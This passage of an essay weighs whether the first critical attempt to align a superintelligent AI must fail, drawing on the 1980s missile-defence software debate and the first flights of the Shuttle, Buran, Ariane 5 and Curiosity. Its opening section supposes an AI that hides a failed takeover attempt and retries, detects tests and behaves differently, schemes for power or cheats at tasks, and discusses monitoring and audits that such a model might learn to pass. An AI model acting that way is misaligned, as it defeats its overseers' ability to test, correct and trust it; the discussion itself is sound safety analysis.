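Yudkowsky's example of the Maginot Line prompted a different objection from one commenter. Germany could not retry its invasion of France any more than France could retry its defence, yet Germany's plan worked. One side often wins a war although neither gets a second attempt, so having a single attempt cannot by itself make failure likely. The commenter is still nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, but because safe tests differ from the real event and the task is difficult. A country can win a war by blundering less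 than its enemy, whereas a spacecraft has to survive heat, vibration and vacuum however badly anyone else performs.

Another reader asked whether an AI trying to take over would also have only one attempt. If so, an early AI might well fail and give people a warning. Others replied that an AI might hide a failed attempt and try again, or be so much more intelligent than people that the task would be easy.

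Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, suggested that being a "first try" is a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit was very much a first try, while launching a capsule identical to ten that have already carried astronauts safely is hardly one. AI developers could therefore make an attempt less of a first by testing the AI in realistic, very similar situations, if they could keep it from recognising the tests. They could also make the attempt less critical by adding monitoring and several layers of safeguards, so that a misaligned AI would do less damage.

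A 2025 proposal on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog would give the developers of a model several attempts at aligning it. They would audit the model at several points in training, using many methods in parallel. If they saw signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again with what they had learned. The risk is that they would repeat this until they had a model that was merely good at passing audits.

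Kokotajlo expects more than one first critical try, because each generation of AIs will help to build the next. For a single try with the usual amount of over-optimism, he estimates the chance of success at about two in three. If two such tries were independent, the chance of both succeeding would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, or about 44 per cent. They may not be independent, since a method that works once is more likely to work again. If they always succeeded or failed together, the chance of both succeeding would be two in three.

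His overall estimate is much gloomier, an 80 or 90 per cent chance of failure if companies carry on as they are. He blames this partly on secrecy and poor understanding of AI, but more on the race between companies. International rules could slow that race.

### Where the sides part

Some of this disagreement can be checked against the record of first runs, which should show whether the Moon landing was a rare exception. If large systems have often done their job the first time anyone relied on them, the performance claim is false, and Yampolskiy would need a reason to think AI will do worse.

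The bridge argument depends on how much can be proved. Programmers have proved some software correct, and one commenter on *Irretrievability* thought a sane civilisation would do the same for at least a critical core of a superintelligence. Yudkowsky rules out a proof that the AI as a whole is safe. Proofs about ordinary programs will do little to resolve this disagreement unless something similar is possible for a trained neural network.

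The two sides also disagree about what share of bugs are catastrophic, which matters most to Yampolskiy's step from "could fail" to "will fail". Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that this share depends on the kind of misalignment. An AI that schemes for power might leave no second chance, while one that has only learned to cheat at its tasks might do limited harm.

The hardest disagreement to settle is over what prior testing, including staged release, shows. Christiano and Marks expect people to learn a great deal about stronger AIs from weaker ones, while Yudkowsky expects those lessons to fall short when they are most needed. A good record of first runs in other fields would not answer his objection, because rockets and bridges cannot detect a test and change their behavior, as an AI might.

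## The same dispute over missile-defence software in the 1980s

In 1985 American computer scientists argued in public about a proposed defence against nuclear missiles. Unlike rockets and bridges, weapons have opponents looking for their weaknesses, and this system's software would face a Soviet enemy trying to fool it. It would also have only one battle in which to work. Much of the present dispute over AI repeats the scientists' arguments.

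### A defence for a single battle

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as "Star Wars". The Soviet Union then had about 9,000 strategic warheads.

A long-range missile is hot and easy to see for the few minutes its engines burn. It then releases about ten warheads, perhaps among decoys, and these coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Their final fall through the atmosphere may take as little as 40 seconds. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), a report by the programme's own computing advisers, describes a defence with at least one layer for each stage. Satellites would shoot at the rising missiles, and ground-based rockets would target warheads that got through.

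The software would have to detect the attack, calculate where each missile was heading, distinguish warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check which shots had hit. Engineers could test a sensor or fire at one or two missiles, but only a nuclear war could test the whole system against thousands of warheads arriving together. The people needed to correct the software, and whatever it was meant to defend, might not survive that war.

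### Parnas's objections

David Parnas had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and had no general objection to weapons research. He sat on the panel that advised the Strategic Defense Initiative office on computing for battle management. On 28 June 1985 he resigned and handed in eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), in which he argued that nobody could build trustworthy software for this defence.

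He began with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If a lorry on a bridge gets slightly heavier, the bridge bends slightly more, so an engineer who has tested a few loads can work out what happens at the loads in between. A program may treat two nearly identical inputs in completely different ways, as the sorting routine did with a list of one number and an empty list. Computer chips have this problem too, but designers build them largely from copies of small circuits that they can test exhaustively, whereas software has little such repetition.

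Programmers therefore depend on trial and error. According to Parnas, they spend at least as long testing and correcting a program as writing it, and companies release it when new errors appear slowly enough to satisfy managers. The corrections continue after release. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A war involving missile defence would last 30 to 90 minutes, leaving no time to find and correct errors.

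It was also impossible to rehearse the war to find the errors beforehand. Parnas wrote that no large software system had ever been "installed without extensive testing under realistic conditions". Even a minor change to an aircraft's software went through ground tests and then flights that closely imitated battle, and bugs still appeared in combat.

The programmers would also have to guess what the enemy would do. Software that aims weapons relies on assumptions about how targets move and how they look to a sensor. The Soviet Union could change both on the day of the attack, and could also destroy parts of the defence. Parnas had seen software keep working after parts of a system failed only where designers could predict the likely failures from experience, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a late answer did no lasting harm. He thought SDI met none of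 these conditions.

Parnas did not expect better methods to rescue the project. In 1977 two Navy laboratories had asked him to rebuild an existing program using the best academic ideas. The job was supposed to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. The methods reduced errors but did not eliminate them, and they worked best for people who had already built something similar, which nobody had done for SDI. Parnas had even less faith in the AI programs of the time, whose developers added a rule whenever they met a case that the old rules got wrong. This usually produced a program whose behaviour they understood poorly and could not predict.

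Parnas said that nobody would ever have good reason to believe the software would work, not that it was bound to fail. This is close to the testing claim. At a debate at Stanford University in December 1985, he explained why this lack of confidence was enough to defeat the project. According to an account in Arms-Discussion Digest (1985) by a member of a group opposed to SDI, he said that the United States would not trust the defence and would keep its own nuclear missiles as if the defence did not exist, but that Soviet planners would have to assume it worked, and their response would leave America worse off.

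This is a good argument against relying on a system that nobody can test, but it gives much less support to Yampolskiy's prediction that the first superintelligence will fail.

### Why a proof would not have been enough

In one of the essays, Parnas considers whether mathematicians could prove the software correct instead. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that did neatly defined mathematical tasks. Researchers have since proved far longer programs correct, so this objection is weaker now, but his other objections do not depend on length.

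The most serious problem is that a proof only shows that a program matches its specification. Nobody knew enough about future Soviet weapons to write a trustworthy specification. A missile defence could meet its specification exactly and still let the warheads through, just as the clinic's software met its specification but listed the most urgent patient last.

The program would also have to keep working after an attack had destroyed some of its computers and sensors. In twenty years Parnas had seen one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it relied on extremely unrealistic assumptions. He added that long proofs tend to contain mistakes when only their author reads them. Computers can check such proofs, although in 1985 they could do so only for small programs.

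Engineers could still have proved narrower claims that did not depend on the enemy, for example that the program would never get stuck in an endless loop. Such proofs would have been useful, but they would not have shown that the defence could stop an attack.

### Parts that predict the whole

The Eastport Study Group, the panel Parnas had left, finished its report in December 1985 and agreed with much of what he had said. The group accepted that such large software would contain errors and that only a war could test the full system. It also thought the designs it had seen were not feasible. Contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first, and had treated the software that controlled them as an extra costing less than five per cent of the total.

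But the group concluded that industry could develop adequate software within several years if the system were structured differently. The contractors' designs relied on computers that shared a record of every object in the sky and closely coordinated the shots. The group preferred small groups of satellites that mostly fought on their own. Two satellites might then waste shots on the same missile, but the group estimated that avoiding this and similar waste would improve performance by only about 20 per cent. In return, engineers could test a small part of the defence and infer how the whole would perform.

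The group compared this with America's nuclear missiles, which nobody had tested in a full-scale attack either. If one type of missile has hit its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners can expect about 80 per cent of a large salvo to hit, because a fault in one missile does not generally cause a fault in another. This was the best answer anyone gave to Parnas on testing, because it would allow small, safe tests to show how well the defence would work in a full-scale attack.

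The answer works only if the parts fail independently. Suppose that a defence has 100 satellites and that each has an 80 per cent chance of working. If their failures are independent, about 80 satellites will work, and the chance that fewer than half do is negligible. But if all 100 run the same program, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the enemy has a trick that fools it, then there is at least a 5 per cent chance that none of them works. Buying more satellites does not reduce that chance. Testing satellites one at a time would reveal their ordinary faults but might never reveal the trick.

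Richard Lipton, a computer scientist at Princeton and a member of the group, offered a partial remedy at the Stanford debate. He proposed platforms with their own sensors, weapons and computers, each running software from a different supplier, one of which could even be the KGB. Different programs are less likely to share a weakness, although they may still share a wrong assumption about Soviet decoys. Parnas replied that the platforms would still form a system, whatever Lipton called them, and that the task was too hard for platforms that did not share information.

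The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a report for Congress, supports Parnas on this. Platforms that shared nothing would each have to follow more objects and might have to sort warheads from decoys without help from the others. Designing platforms to share a little information reliably would be nearly as hard as designing them to share a lot. The Office also noted that nobody had released the analysis behind the 20 per cent estimate.

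Lipton's example was the American banking system, which consists of independent parts, works reasonably well and has never been tested as a whole. Parnas answered with a story about a fraudulent cheque for $38,000 that carried one bank's name and another bank's magnetic code, so the two banks sent it back and forth until the money was gone. Lipton pointed out that the banking system had not collapsed. He was right that a loosely connected system can survive many failures, but a bank can afford to lose $38,000, while a single warhead that gets through a missile defence may destroy a city.

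Members of the panel had already met Parnas in a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1985. Charles Seitz, who helped write the Eastport report, argued there for a structure like a military chain of command, in which each level passes summaries up and orders down. Joseph Weizenbaum, on Parnas's side, argued that nobody can write software for a system whose specification they cannot know in advance, as Bowyer recounts in *Video Review*. Danny Cohen, who had chaired the panel, cited the space shuttle as an example of large and complex software. Parnas replied that NASA can postpone a launch up to the last second, but a president cannot phone the Soviet Union and ask it to postpone a war.

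Bowyer (2002), in *“Star Wars” Revisited*, built a university course around this debate and judged that Parnas was essentially right and that Seitz had not refuted him. In Bowyer's simplified version, Parnas said "We can't test it" and Seitz replied "We can build it". That may be fair to what Seitz said in the debate, but it leaves out the Eastport report's answer about testing, which depended on the system's parts being independent of each other. Nobody had shown that they were.

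### The telephone network and other precedents

John McCarthy of Stanford, a founder of AI research who had also developed methods for proving programs correct, drafted several replies to the critics during 1985. In a letter dated 31 July, McCarthy (1985) answered that larger programs had already gone straight into successful use. His example was the software that the telephone company AT&T had used to switch the country to electronic exchanges. He said that it was 50 million lines long, against an official estimate of six to ten million instructions for SDI, and that it had worked well from the moment AT&T turned it on.

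If that is right, the telephone software nearly refutes the performance claim. But engineers who designed and maintained AT&T's switching systems wrote in a letter to Congress, quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, that new equipment rarely performed reliably when it was first added to the network. They estimated that the software had about one error per thousand lines when it was installed, even after rigorous tests. At that rate, 50 million new lines would contain 50,000 errors.

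The two accounts are partly compatible. The defect claim differs from the performance claim, since a network with thousands of bugs may still carry most calls on its first day. But the Office concluded that the network had become highly dependable only after long use and many modifications. Telephone engineers had about a hundred years of experience with switching, and each new system differed only a little from the last. If an exchange failed, they could reroute calls and put the old equipment back until they had repaired the new.

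Customers also helped to hide the failures. According to a contributor to Arms-Discussion Digest, whose friend had worked on the software in the 1970s, a caller cut off at a payphone in Manhattan would simply dial again, unaware that 25,000 other calls had dropped at the same moment. The story is second-hand, but it helps to explain how McCarthy and the engineers could have such different impressions of the same network.

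McCarthy's more general argument holds up better. In *Computing for SDI* (1985), another set of drafts, he wrote that no law of computer science prevents making a large program reliable without testing it in war. He argued that programs already contained parts for emergencies too dangerous to stage, and that engineers could prove some parts correct and test the rest in simulated battles more demanding than a real one. In an August draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), he repeated that nobody had fully explored these methods.

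Parnas had not claimed that there was such a law, though some of his allies came close to it. He doubted the simulations because engineers cannot simulate a decoy they have not thought of, even if they simulate twice as many missiles as the enemy owns. The Office of Technology Assessment added that people normally check a simulation by comparing its predictions with real events, and there were none for a nuclear battle.

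McCarthy also pointed out that a defence does not have to be perfect to deter an attack. The two sides were partly talking about different systems. Parnas started from Reagan's stated goal and asked whether the country could trust the defence enough for it to make nuclear missiles obsolete. The Eastport group expected the first version only to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, and a defence with a fair chance of working might do that. This weaker requirement made much of SDI's software problem easier. But such a system would still have left the country relying on nuclear deterrence, which Reagan had promised to make unnecessary.

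In his December notes, also headed *Statement on SDI* (1985), McCarthy proposed surveying large military, space and commercial systems to find out what share of their failures, delays and extra costs came from software. He expected the share to be small because hardware seemed to cause far more failures in the space programme, though he admitted he was relying on newspaper reports. In any case, hardware failures were a poor guide to a system in which one program would direct everything else.

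As another precedent, SDI officials told the Office that the United States had deployed the Minuteman nuclear missile and AEGIS, the Navy's system for defending ships, without complete system tests. This counts against the claim that people never rely on a large system before testing all of it. But Parnas had written of extensive, not complete, testing, and both systems had plenty of partial tests. The Office described the success of AEGIS as not yet fully determined. The two cases show that governments will depend on weapons they cannot fully test, but not that the weapons would have worked.

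### The assessment of 1988

Congress had asked the Office to examine whether anyone could meet SDI's software requirements. Its advisory panel included both Parnas and Seitz. The Office's seventh main finding was that the defence would have a significant probability of "catastrophic failure" the first, and presumably only, time it was used in a real war. By "significant" the Office meant large enough to take seriously, but it gave no figure.

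The Office defined a catastrophic failure as a fall in performance of 90 per cent or more, a threshold it said it had chosen arbitrarily. By that definition, a defence built to stop 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically only if it stopped 1,000 or fewer. Stopping 5,000 would not count as a catastrophic failure, although the other 5,000 would destroy the country. The Office took seriously the possibility of an almost total collapse, not just a partial failure, so its finding is bolder than it may sound.

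The Office reached this conclusion by listing what makes people confident in large systems and comparing SDI with the telephone network and with Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence meant to protect a small area. It did not rely on counting bugs, since both sides agreed that there would be bugs.

| Reason for confidence | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have used it long and hard | Yes | No | No |
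| Its surroundings are predictable | Yes | No | No |
| Failures cost users little | Yes | No | No |
| Its requirements rarely change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Engineers know earlier systems like it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Its design is simple | Yes | Uncertain | Unknown |
| Its developers work in a disciplined way | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

Changing requirements were a particular problem because Soviet engineers would partly decide how often the software had to change. Every new decoy might call for new code, and the Americans would need to retest the system after each change before trusting it. In old and complicated programs, corrections eventually introduce more errors than they remove. The Office thought the defence might not even pass the more realistic peacetime tests.

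Frederick Brooks, who wrote a classic book on managing software projects, disagreed. He told a Senate hearing that he saw "no reason why we could not build" the software with existing methods. Yet he had also advised engineers working on a new kind of system to plan to throw the first version away, because even the best planning will not get it right the first time. These views are compatible if the bad version fails in a test. SDI's builders could have thrown away several versions during development, but they would have had no time to replace one that failed in a war.

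The Office based its finding on careful judgement, not measurement. It reported that nobody knew how to measure the dependability of such software. Its comparison shows that SDI lacked the usual reasons for confidence, but not how likely the system was to fail.

### What happened afterwards

The United States never built the system, as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, so events did not settle the argument. In 2025, President Trump revived the idea of interceptors in orbit under the name Golden Dome. Smaller missile defences have meanwhile produced some evidence.

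On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery meant to protect the area did not fire. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, traced the failure to how the software kept time. The system counted tenths of a second and multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer cut it off after 24 binary digits, losing about 0.000000095 seconds at every tick.

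After 100 hours of continuous running, the clock had counted 3.6 million ticks, and the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The radar searched the wrong part of the sky for the missile, found nothing and dropped the target.

The designers had expected Patriot to shoot mainly at aircraft and to run for only a few hours before the crew moved it. Israel had warned the Americans two weeks before the attack that the system lost accuracy after running for eight hours. The Army wrote a correction within days, but it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack.

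Patriot had been in service for years and used in combat for weeks, so this was not a failure at first deployment, but it supports Parnas on other points. The bug appeared when people used the system in a way its designers had not expected, and the usual remedy of correcting software in the field came one day too late. The failure also shows why the Eastport group's reasoning about independent parts was risky, since every battery that had run the same software for as long would have had the same error.

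Since 2004 the United States has kept interceptors in Alaska and California to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea. On the public record, they hit their targets in 12 of 20 intercept tests between October 1999 and December 2023, including 7 of the 12 tests held after the first interceptors were placed in their silos. In the first of those 12 tests, in December 2004, a minor software fault made the interceptor shut down before launch. In the next, a mechanical fault kept the interceptor in its silo. Earlier attempts to destroy a missile by hitting it had a lower success rate. Bowyer quotes a count of six successes in 20 tests over about fifteen years, none against a target that took serious evasive action.

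Bowyer suggests that a small threat changes the problem, because the defender can have far more capacity than it needs. If each interceptor has a 7 in 12 chance of hitting, and four of them fire at one warhead, the chance that all four miss is (5/12)⁴, or about 3 per cent, again assuming that failures are independent. In December 2010 an interceptor missed because vibration upset its guidance unit. Others already in their silos had a unit of the same design, so four of those fired at one warhead might all have missed for the same reason.

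## How large systems have fared on their first real run

Spaceflight gives better evidence than missile defence, because a launch or a landing is a definite first deployment and engineers usually write down what happened. The American Space Shuttle, the Soviet shuttle Buran and the Mars rover Curiosity all worked as intended on their first real run. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, 39 seconds after its main engine started.

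### The Space Shuttle: a fault twenty minutes before launch

The Shuttle, Danny Cohen's example in the MIT debate, first flew into orbit in April 1981 with two astronauts aboard, so lives depended on its software from the start. Garman (1981), deputy chief of the NASA division responsible for the software, thought it might be the largest flight-software project the United States had ever undertaken. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* describes hundreds of programmers and analysts and thousands of hours of tests and simulations.

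Four of the Shuttle's five computers ran identical software from IBM. This protected the crew if a computer broke, but one bug could stop all four at once. NASA therefore had another company, Rockwell, write a backup program for the fifth computer. The backup stayed up to date by monitoring the data that the main computers fetched from the Shuttle's sensors. If data appeared on a channel at an unexpected time, the backup ignored that channel so that errors in the main software could not spread to it.

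On 10 April, about 20 minutes before the planned launch, the astronauts and technicians tried to start the backup computer but could not get it to synchronise with the other four, so NASA called off the launch. The main software had been slightly out of step since someone switched on the first computer, but almost everyone blamed the backup because the main software had seemed to run perfectly for nearly 30 hours.

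When that computer started, it used the current time to calculate when, shortly afterwards, its repeating tasks should begin. Computers that each read a clock would get slightly different times, so the software normally used the time of the first entry in its queue of upcoming tasks, which was always close to the present. At the very first start, the queue was supposed to be empty, and the computer would then read its clock instead.

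About two years before the flight, programmers had changed the start-up code to use a shared routine that contained a short delay. The delay left an entry in the queue, and the computer treated that entry as the current time. This did no harm while the delay was very short, but a year later programmers lengthened it slightly to fix a different problem. After that, there was a 1 in 67 chance that the calculated starting time would appear to have already passed. If it did, the operating system would postpone the start by one cycle, and nearly every task in the main computers would run one cycle late.

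A few tasks did not depend on the calculation and still ran on time. One of them fetched commands from the ground. The backup registered this data as arriving a cycle early, so it ignored two of the four groups of channels that carried most of the guidance and control readings.

Engineers understood most of this by early afternoon. Restarting the computers that night cleared the fault, and the engineers knew it could not reappear in flight once the computers had started correctly. The Shuttle took off on Sunday 12 April. An IBM analyst worked out the exact cause about eight hours later, while the astronauts were in orbit. According to NASA's *40 Years Ago*, the two-day flight had very few problems and met all its objectives. The most alarming surprise was in the hardware. The noise of the launch had knocked off 16 heat-protection tiles, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Shuttle's First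 Crisis*.

Garman says the bug never endangered the flight. But it was very hard to find by testing, because most simulations began from a saved state to save money and so skipped the start-up code. One laboratory apparently did see the fault about four months before the flight, but nobody could reproduce it. Late changes were a problem throughout the project. Macina, one of the developers interviewed in *Shuttle Primary Computer System*, recalled rushing to add them, knowing that any problems would have to be found in later tests.

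NASA was able to postpone the launch, as Parnas later pointed out to Cohen. The computers had a 66 in 67 chance of starting synchronized, in which case the launch would have gone ahead on Friday and nobody would have known about the bug.

### Buran: a correct turn that looked like a failure

Buran flew once, on 15 November 1988, with nobody on board. It circled the Earth twice and landed on a runway after just under three and a half hours. It glided down, so it could not have gone around for a second attempt at landing.

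Buran's computers controlled 52 onboard systems. No count of its lines of code seems to have been published, but the tape that stored the programs and other data held about 3.3 megabytes, converted from the capacity given in Buran.fr's *The Soviets spaceship's on-board computers*.

Buran's developers rehearsed its landing far more realistically than anyone could have rehearsed a nuclear battle. Balashov's *Problems and Methodology of Automatic Landing Complex Creation* lists 6,000 computer simulations and 60 automatic landings by an airliner adapted to handle like Buran. A full-size copy of Buran, fitted with jet engines to take off by itself, made at least seven to ten more automatic landings. Karimov's *Control of Onboard Complex of Equipment* describes ground tests in which engineers connected the control software to real or simulated equipment, then broke connections and distorted signals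 to see how it would respond. The rocket that carried Buran had already flown once without it.

On 29 October, a computer stopped the countdown for the first launch attempt 51 seconds before lift-off, according to TASS. Equipment for aiming the rocket had not moved away properly. The launch went ahead two weeks later in a storm.

As Buran approached the runway, it had to circle to one side to lose height and speed. It went north, although simulations had given only a 3 per cent chance of that from its position, according to Kirpischikov's *Trajectories of BURAN Orbiter's Descent and Landing*. Lukashevich (2018), in *«Буран»*, a Russian-language history of the flight, says that the flight directors first thought the control system had failed and that they should blow the ship up with the explosives it carried for such an emergency. Stepan Mikoyan, who was responsible for the descent, suggested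 waiting a little. Buran completed its turn and touched down within a second of the predicted time, in a wind of about 15 metres per second.

The software worked correctly when it took the ship along the northern route, which the designers had allowed for. But the staff following the flight had drawn only the more likely routes on their screens, and the people who knew the software best nearly destroyed the ship as a result.

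The landing was less exact than officials told the Soviet public. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Shuttle Almost Right on Money* (1988) reported that the head of the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos said Buran had landed 1.5 metres from the planned spot. Lukashevich puts the touchdown 190 metres short, and explains that in the excitement officials had measured from the runway markings meant for ordinary aircraft. The rules allowed Buran to land up to 700 metres short, so both figures are well within the limits.

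The hardware did worse. Glare from the engines set off the rocket's fire sensors, and the fire-protection system used up all its gas in the first 70 seconds. Three neighbouring tiles came off the left wing, and hot gas burned through the surface. Lukashevich thinks the wing survived only because the heating was brief.

Georgii Priss, who led the development of Buran's control system, said in Gerovitch's *Interview with Georgii Priss* that it had "not a single malfunction". He was speaking about his own work fourteen years after the flight, and he gave the wrong dates for both launch attempts. But no other account of the flight describes a failure of the control software. Buran never flew again, so nobody learned whether the software had bugs that one short flight did not trigger.

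### Ariane 5: working code on a different rocket

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, carrying four scientific satellites. Its guidance depended on two identical units that measured the rocket's motion and orientation. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, an earlier rocket on which it had worked well.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains what happened about 37 seconds after the main engine started:

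1. A routine in the backup unit calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed.
2. The program tried to convert this number from a 64-bit format, which can hold very large values, to a 16-bit whole number, which can hold nothing above 32,767. The number was too big, and the conversion caused an error.
3. No code protected this particular conversion, so the unit followed its general rule for errors and shut itself down.
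4. About a twentieth of a second later, the active unit made the same calculation, met the same error and also shut down. The main computer could not switch to the backup, which had already stopped.
5. As it stopped, the active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern. The main computer treated this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a turn that the rocket had not made.
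6. The rocket veered until it was flying at more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air. The air tore the boosters loose, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The routine that caused the failure had no purpose in flight. It aligned the guidance units while the rocket stood still before launch. On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that they could restart a countdown stopped in its last few seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used this option once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need it, but the developers kept the routine because they did not want to change software that worked.

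On Ariane 4 the number could never grow too big in those 40 seconds, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. Developers had looked for conversions that might fail and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. They judged that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, and the board found no evidence that anyone had checked this against a flight path.

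The same code was therefore harmless on one rocket but fatal to another, despite its record of successful flights. Something similar happened to Mars Observer, whose valves had a good record on satellites that used them differently.

The shutdown followed the specification, which required a unit to stop after any error. That rule makes sense for hardware failures, because the other unit is probably still working, but not for a bug that both units share. The board said that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates. It also criticised a general assumption in the programme that software is correct until shown to be faulty, and recommended assuming that software is faulty until shown to be correct.

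Engineers could have caught the problem on the ground. They tested the guidance units thoroughly for vibration and other conditions, but never with Ariane 5's flight path, which the partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification. They also ran many simulations of the complete flight, but in 1992 they decided to use a software imitation of the guidance units in them, partly because they considered the real units already proven. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the real flight path, and it failed in the same way.

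The Ariane 5 inquiry board praised the quality of the project's engineering and documents, and noted that reviewers had dealt with thousands of other problems. The failure is strong evidence that good engineers can miss a fatal bug, but it gives little reason to think that testing could not have found this one.

### Curiosity: a landing nobody could rehearse in full

The rover Curiosity landed on Mars on 5 August 2012, Pacific time. A parachute slowed the spacecraft, and then a rocket-powered stage lowered the rover to the ground and flew off to crash at a safe distance. Radio signals took 14 minutes to reach Earth, so by the time engineers heard that the landing had begun, it was already over.

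*Mars Code* (Holzmann, 2014) describes how JPL prepared the software. Holzmann, a senior researcher there, says the mission used more code than all previous missions to Mars combined. A slide from one of his talks, which Durusau copied on a blog, puts the code at 3.8 million lines. The software ran as 120 parallel tasks, which can interfere with one another depending on tiny differences in timing, as the Shuttle's did.

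The team held 145 code reviews between 2008 and 2012. Every night, four programs searched the code for common mistakes, with surprisingly little overlap in what they found. For some critical parts, the team also used a model checker, a program that checks whether any possible order of running parallel tasks breaks a stated requirement. It found subtle flaws in most of the parts they examined. The largest of these parts had about 45,000 lines, little more than one per cent of the total, and the team checked a simplified model of it.

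None of this was a full rehearsal for the landing. Holzmann says that such software is hard to test under realistic conditions, and that the landing code is used just once. On Earth the rover weighs more than two and a half times as much as on Mars, and the air is far thicker.

Engineers could still correct Curiosity's software after the spacecraft launched in November 2011. According to The Planetary Society's *Curiosity sol 4* (2012), it left Earth with one version of the landing software, and engineers replaced it with a newer one in June 2012, two months before they needed it. An earlier update had let the spacecraft begin normal use of the camera that navigates by the stars, according to JPL's *Mars Science Laboratory Mission Status Report*. NASA had gone further with the rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Their landing software was not going to be ready by launch, so engineers sent them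 a complete replacement during the flight.

JPL had planned for such changes from the beginning, as chief software engineer Ben Cichy explained in JPL's *NASA Curiosity Mars Rover Installing Smarts for Driving*. The changes were risky, since a faulty update had cut off contact with Viking 1, but they gave the team about six more months to work on the one part of the mission it could not repeat.

Holzmann reports that the spacecraft performed flawlessly in delivering the Curiosity rover, though later in the same article he calls the software's performance so far "nearly flawless". By the time Curiosity had spent a decade on Mars, engineers were preparing a sixth full update of the software. Holloway, Denison and colleagues describe this update in *Six Years and 184 Tickets* and list fixing bugs as one purpose of such updates.

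### Whether a second program helps

All four projects had spare computers, but their designers disagreed about whether a spare should run different software. Ariane 5's guidance units ran the same program and failed together. Buran also ran one program on all its main computers. Priss said that no other organisation could have written a second program, and testing it would have taken time and money the project did not have.

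The Shuttle's backup software was written by a different company from the one that wrote its main software. Curiosity's second computer was ready to take over if the main one failed, and ran a simpler version of the landing software that the team named "second chance".

Neither backup was needed to save the first flight or landing. On the Shuttle, the backup's only visible effect was to delay the launch. It was partly responsible for the fault, because programmers had changed the main software so that the backup could follow it. Garman wrote that people on the project still argued about whether the backup had made the Shuttle more reliable overall, although almost everyone felt more comfortable with it. Ariane 5 is the only case where a different program might have saved the mission, if its programmers had not made the same assumption about horizontal speed.

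### How many defects remain after testing

The usual way to compare the quality of programs is to count defects per thousand lines of code. In a 2008 article, Holzmann gave the industry's rule of thumb as about one defect per thousand lines remaining after all reviews and tests. Exceptional effort can sometimes reduce this to one per ten thousand. He believed nobody knew how to reliably get a large program down to zero.

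These are an expert's round numbers from eighteen years ago, and the article gives no data to support them, though the higher rate agrees with the AT&T engineers' estimate for telephone software in the 1980s. Neither rate can be observed directly, because testers cannot count the defects they miss.

At those rates, the 3.8 million lines written for Curiosity would have contained about 3,800 defects with ordinary care and 380 with exceptional care. Holzmann estimates that the software for the first Moon landing was equivalent to about 7,500 lines, which would have contained seven or eight defects with ordinary care and perhaps one with exceptional care. He notes that even the early lunar missions had some unexpected software problems in flight.

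Each mission to Mars has carried more than twice as much code as the one before it, according to Communications of the ACM. If a new program is twice as long as the last one, programmers have to halve the number of defects per line to end up with the same total.

Most of the expense of achieving a low defect rate is labour. Garman called the Shuttle's software very expensive. Macina said that the developers had put all their effort into the first flight, and that they cut back on testing afterwards so that they could prepare for many flights. On Curiosity, reviewers and automatic tools raised about 40,000 points about the code, and programmers changed it in response to roughly 84 per cent of them, which is more than 33,000 changes, or about nine per thousand lines. Many of these points were probably minor, so this is not a count of bugs, but it gives some idea of how much work it takes to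 produce a program that lands a spacecraft correctly the first time.

The estimate for Curiosity also shows that a defect count is a poor predictor of whether a single mission will succeed. If the rule of thumb is even roughly right, the rover landed safely with hundreds of defects in its software. Ariane 5 failed because of one unprotected conversion and a bad rule for handling the resulting error.

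### The cases against three tests

The table covers only how well the software worked, not the tiles or the fire sensors. It also includes one system from outside spaceflight, the driverless line 14 of the Paris Metro, whose builders proved its safety software correct before the line opened in 1998.

| First real run | No defect ever found | No dangerous failure | Mission achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
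| Space Shuttle, 1981 | No | Yes | Yes, two days late |
| Buran, 1988 | Not in its one flight | Yes | Yes |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | No | No | No |
| Curiosity landing, 2012 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Metro line 14, 1998 | None reported in the proved part | Yes | Yes |

The performance claim, that no large program does its job at first real use, is false. Curiosity's software landed the rover on its first attempt, and nobody can postpone a landing once the spacecraft has reached the atmosphere. The Shuttle is a less clear counterexample, because the failed attempt on Friday could be counted as its first real use.

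These cases fit Yampolskiy's first premise much better if it means only that large programs ship with bugs. Engineers found bugs in the software of the Shuttle, Ariane 5 and Curiosity, and Buran's single flight was too short to show that its software had none. But two of the three programs with known bugs still did their job, so the premise, read this way, does little to support his conclusion that a first attempt will fail.

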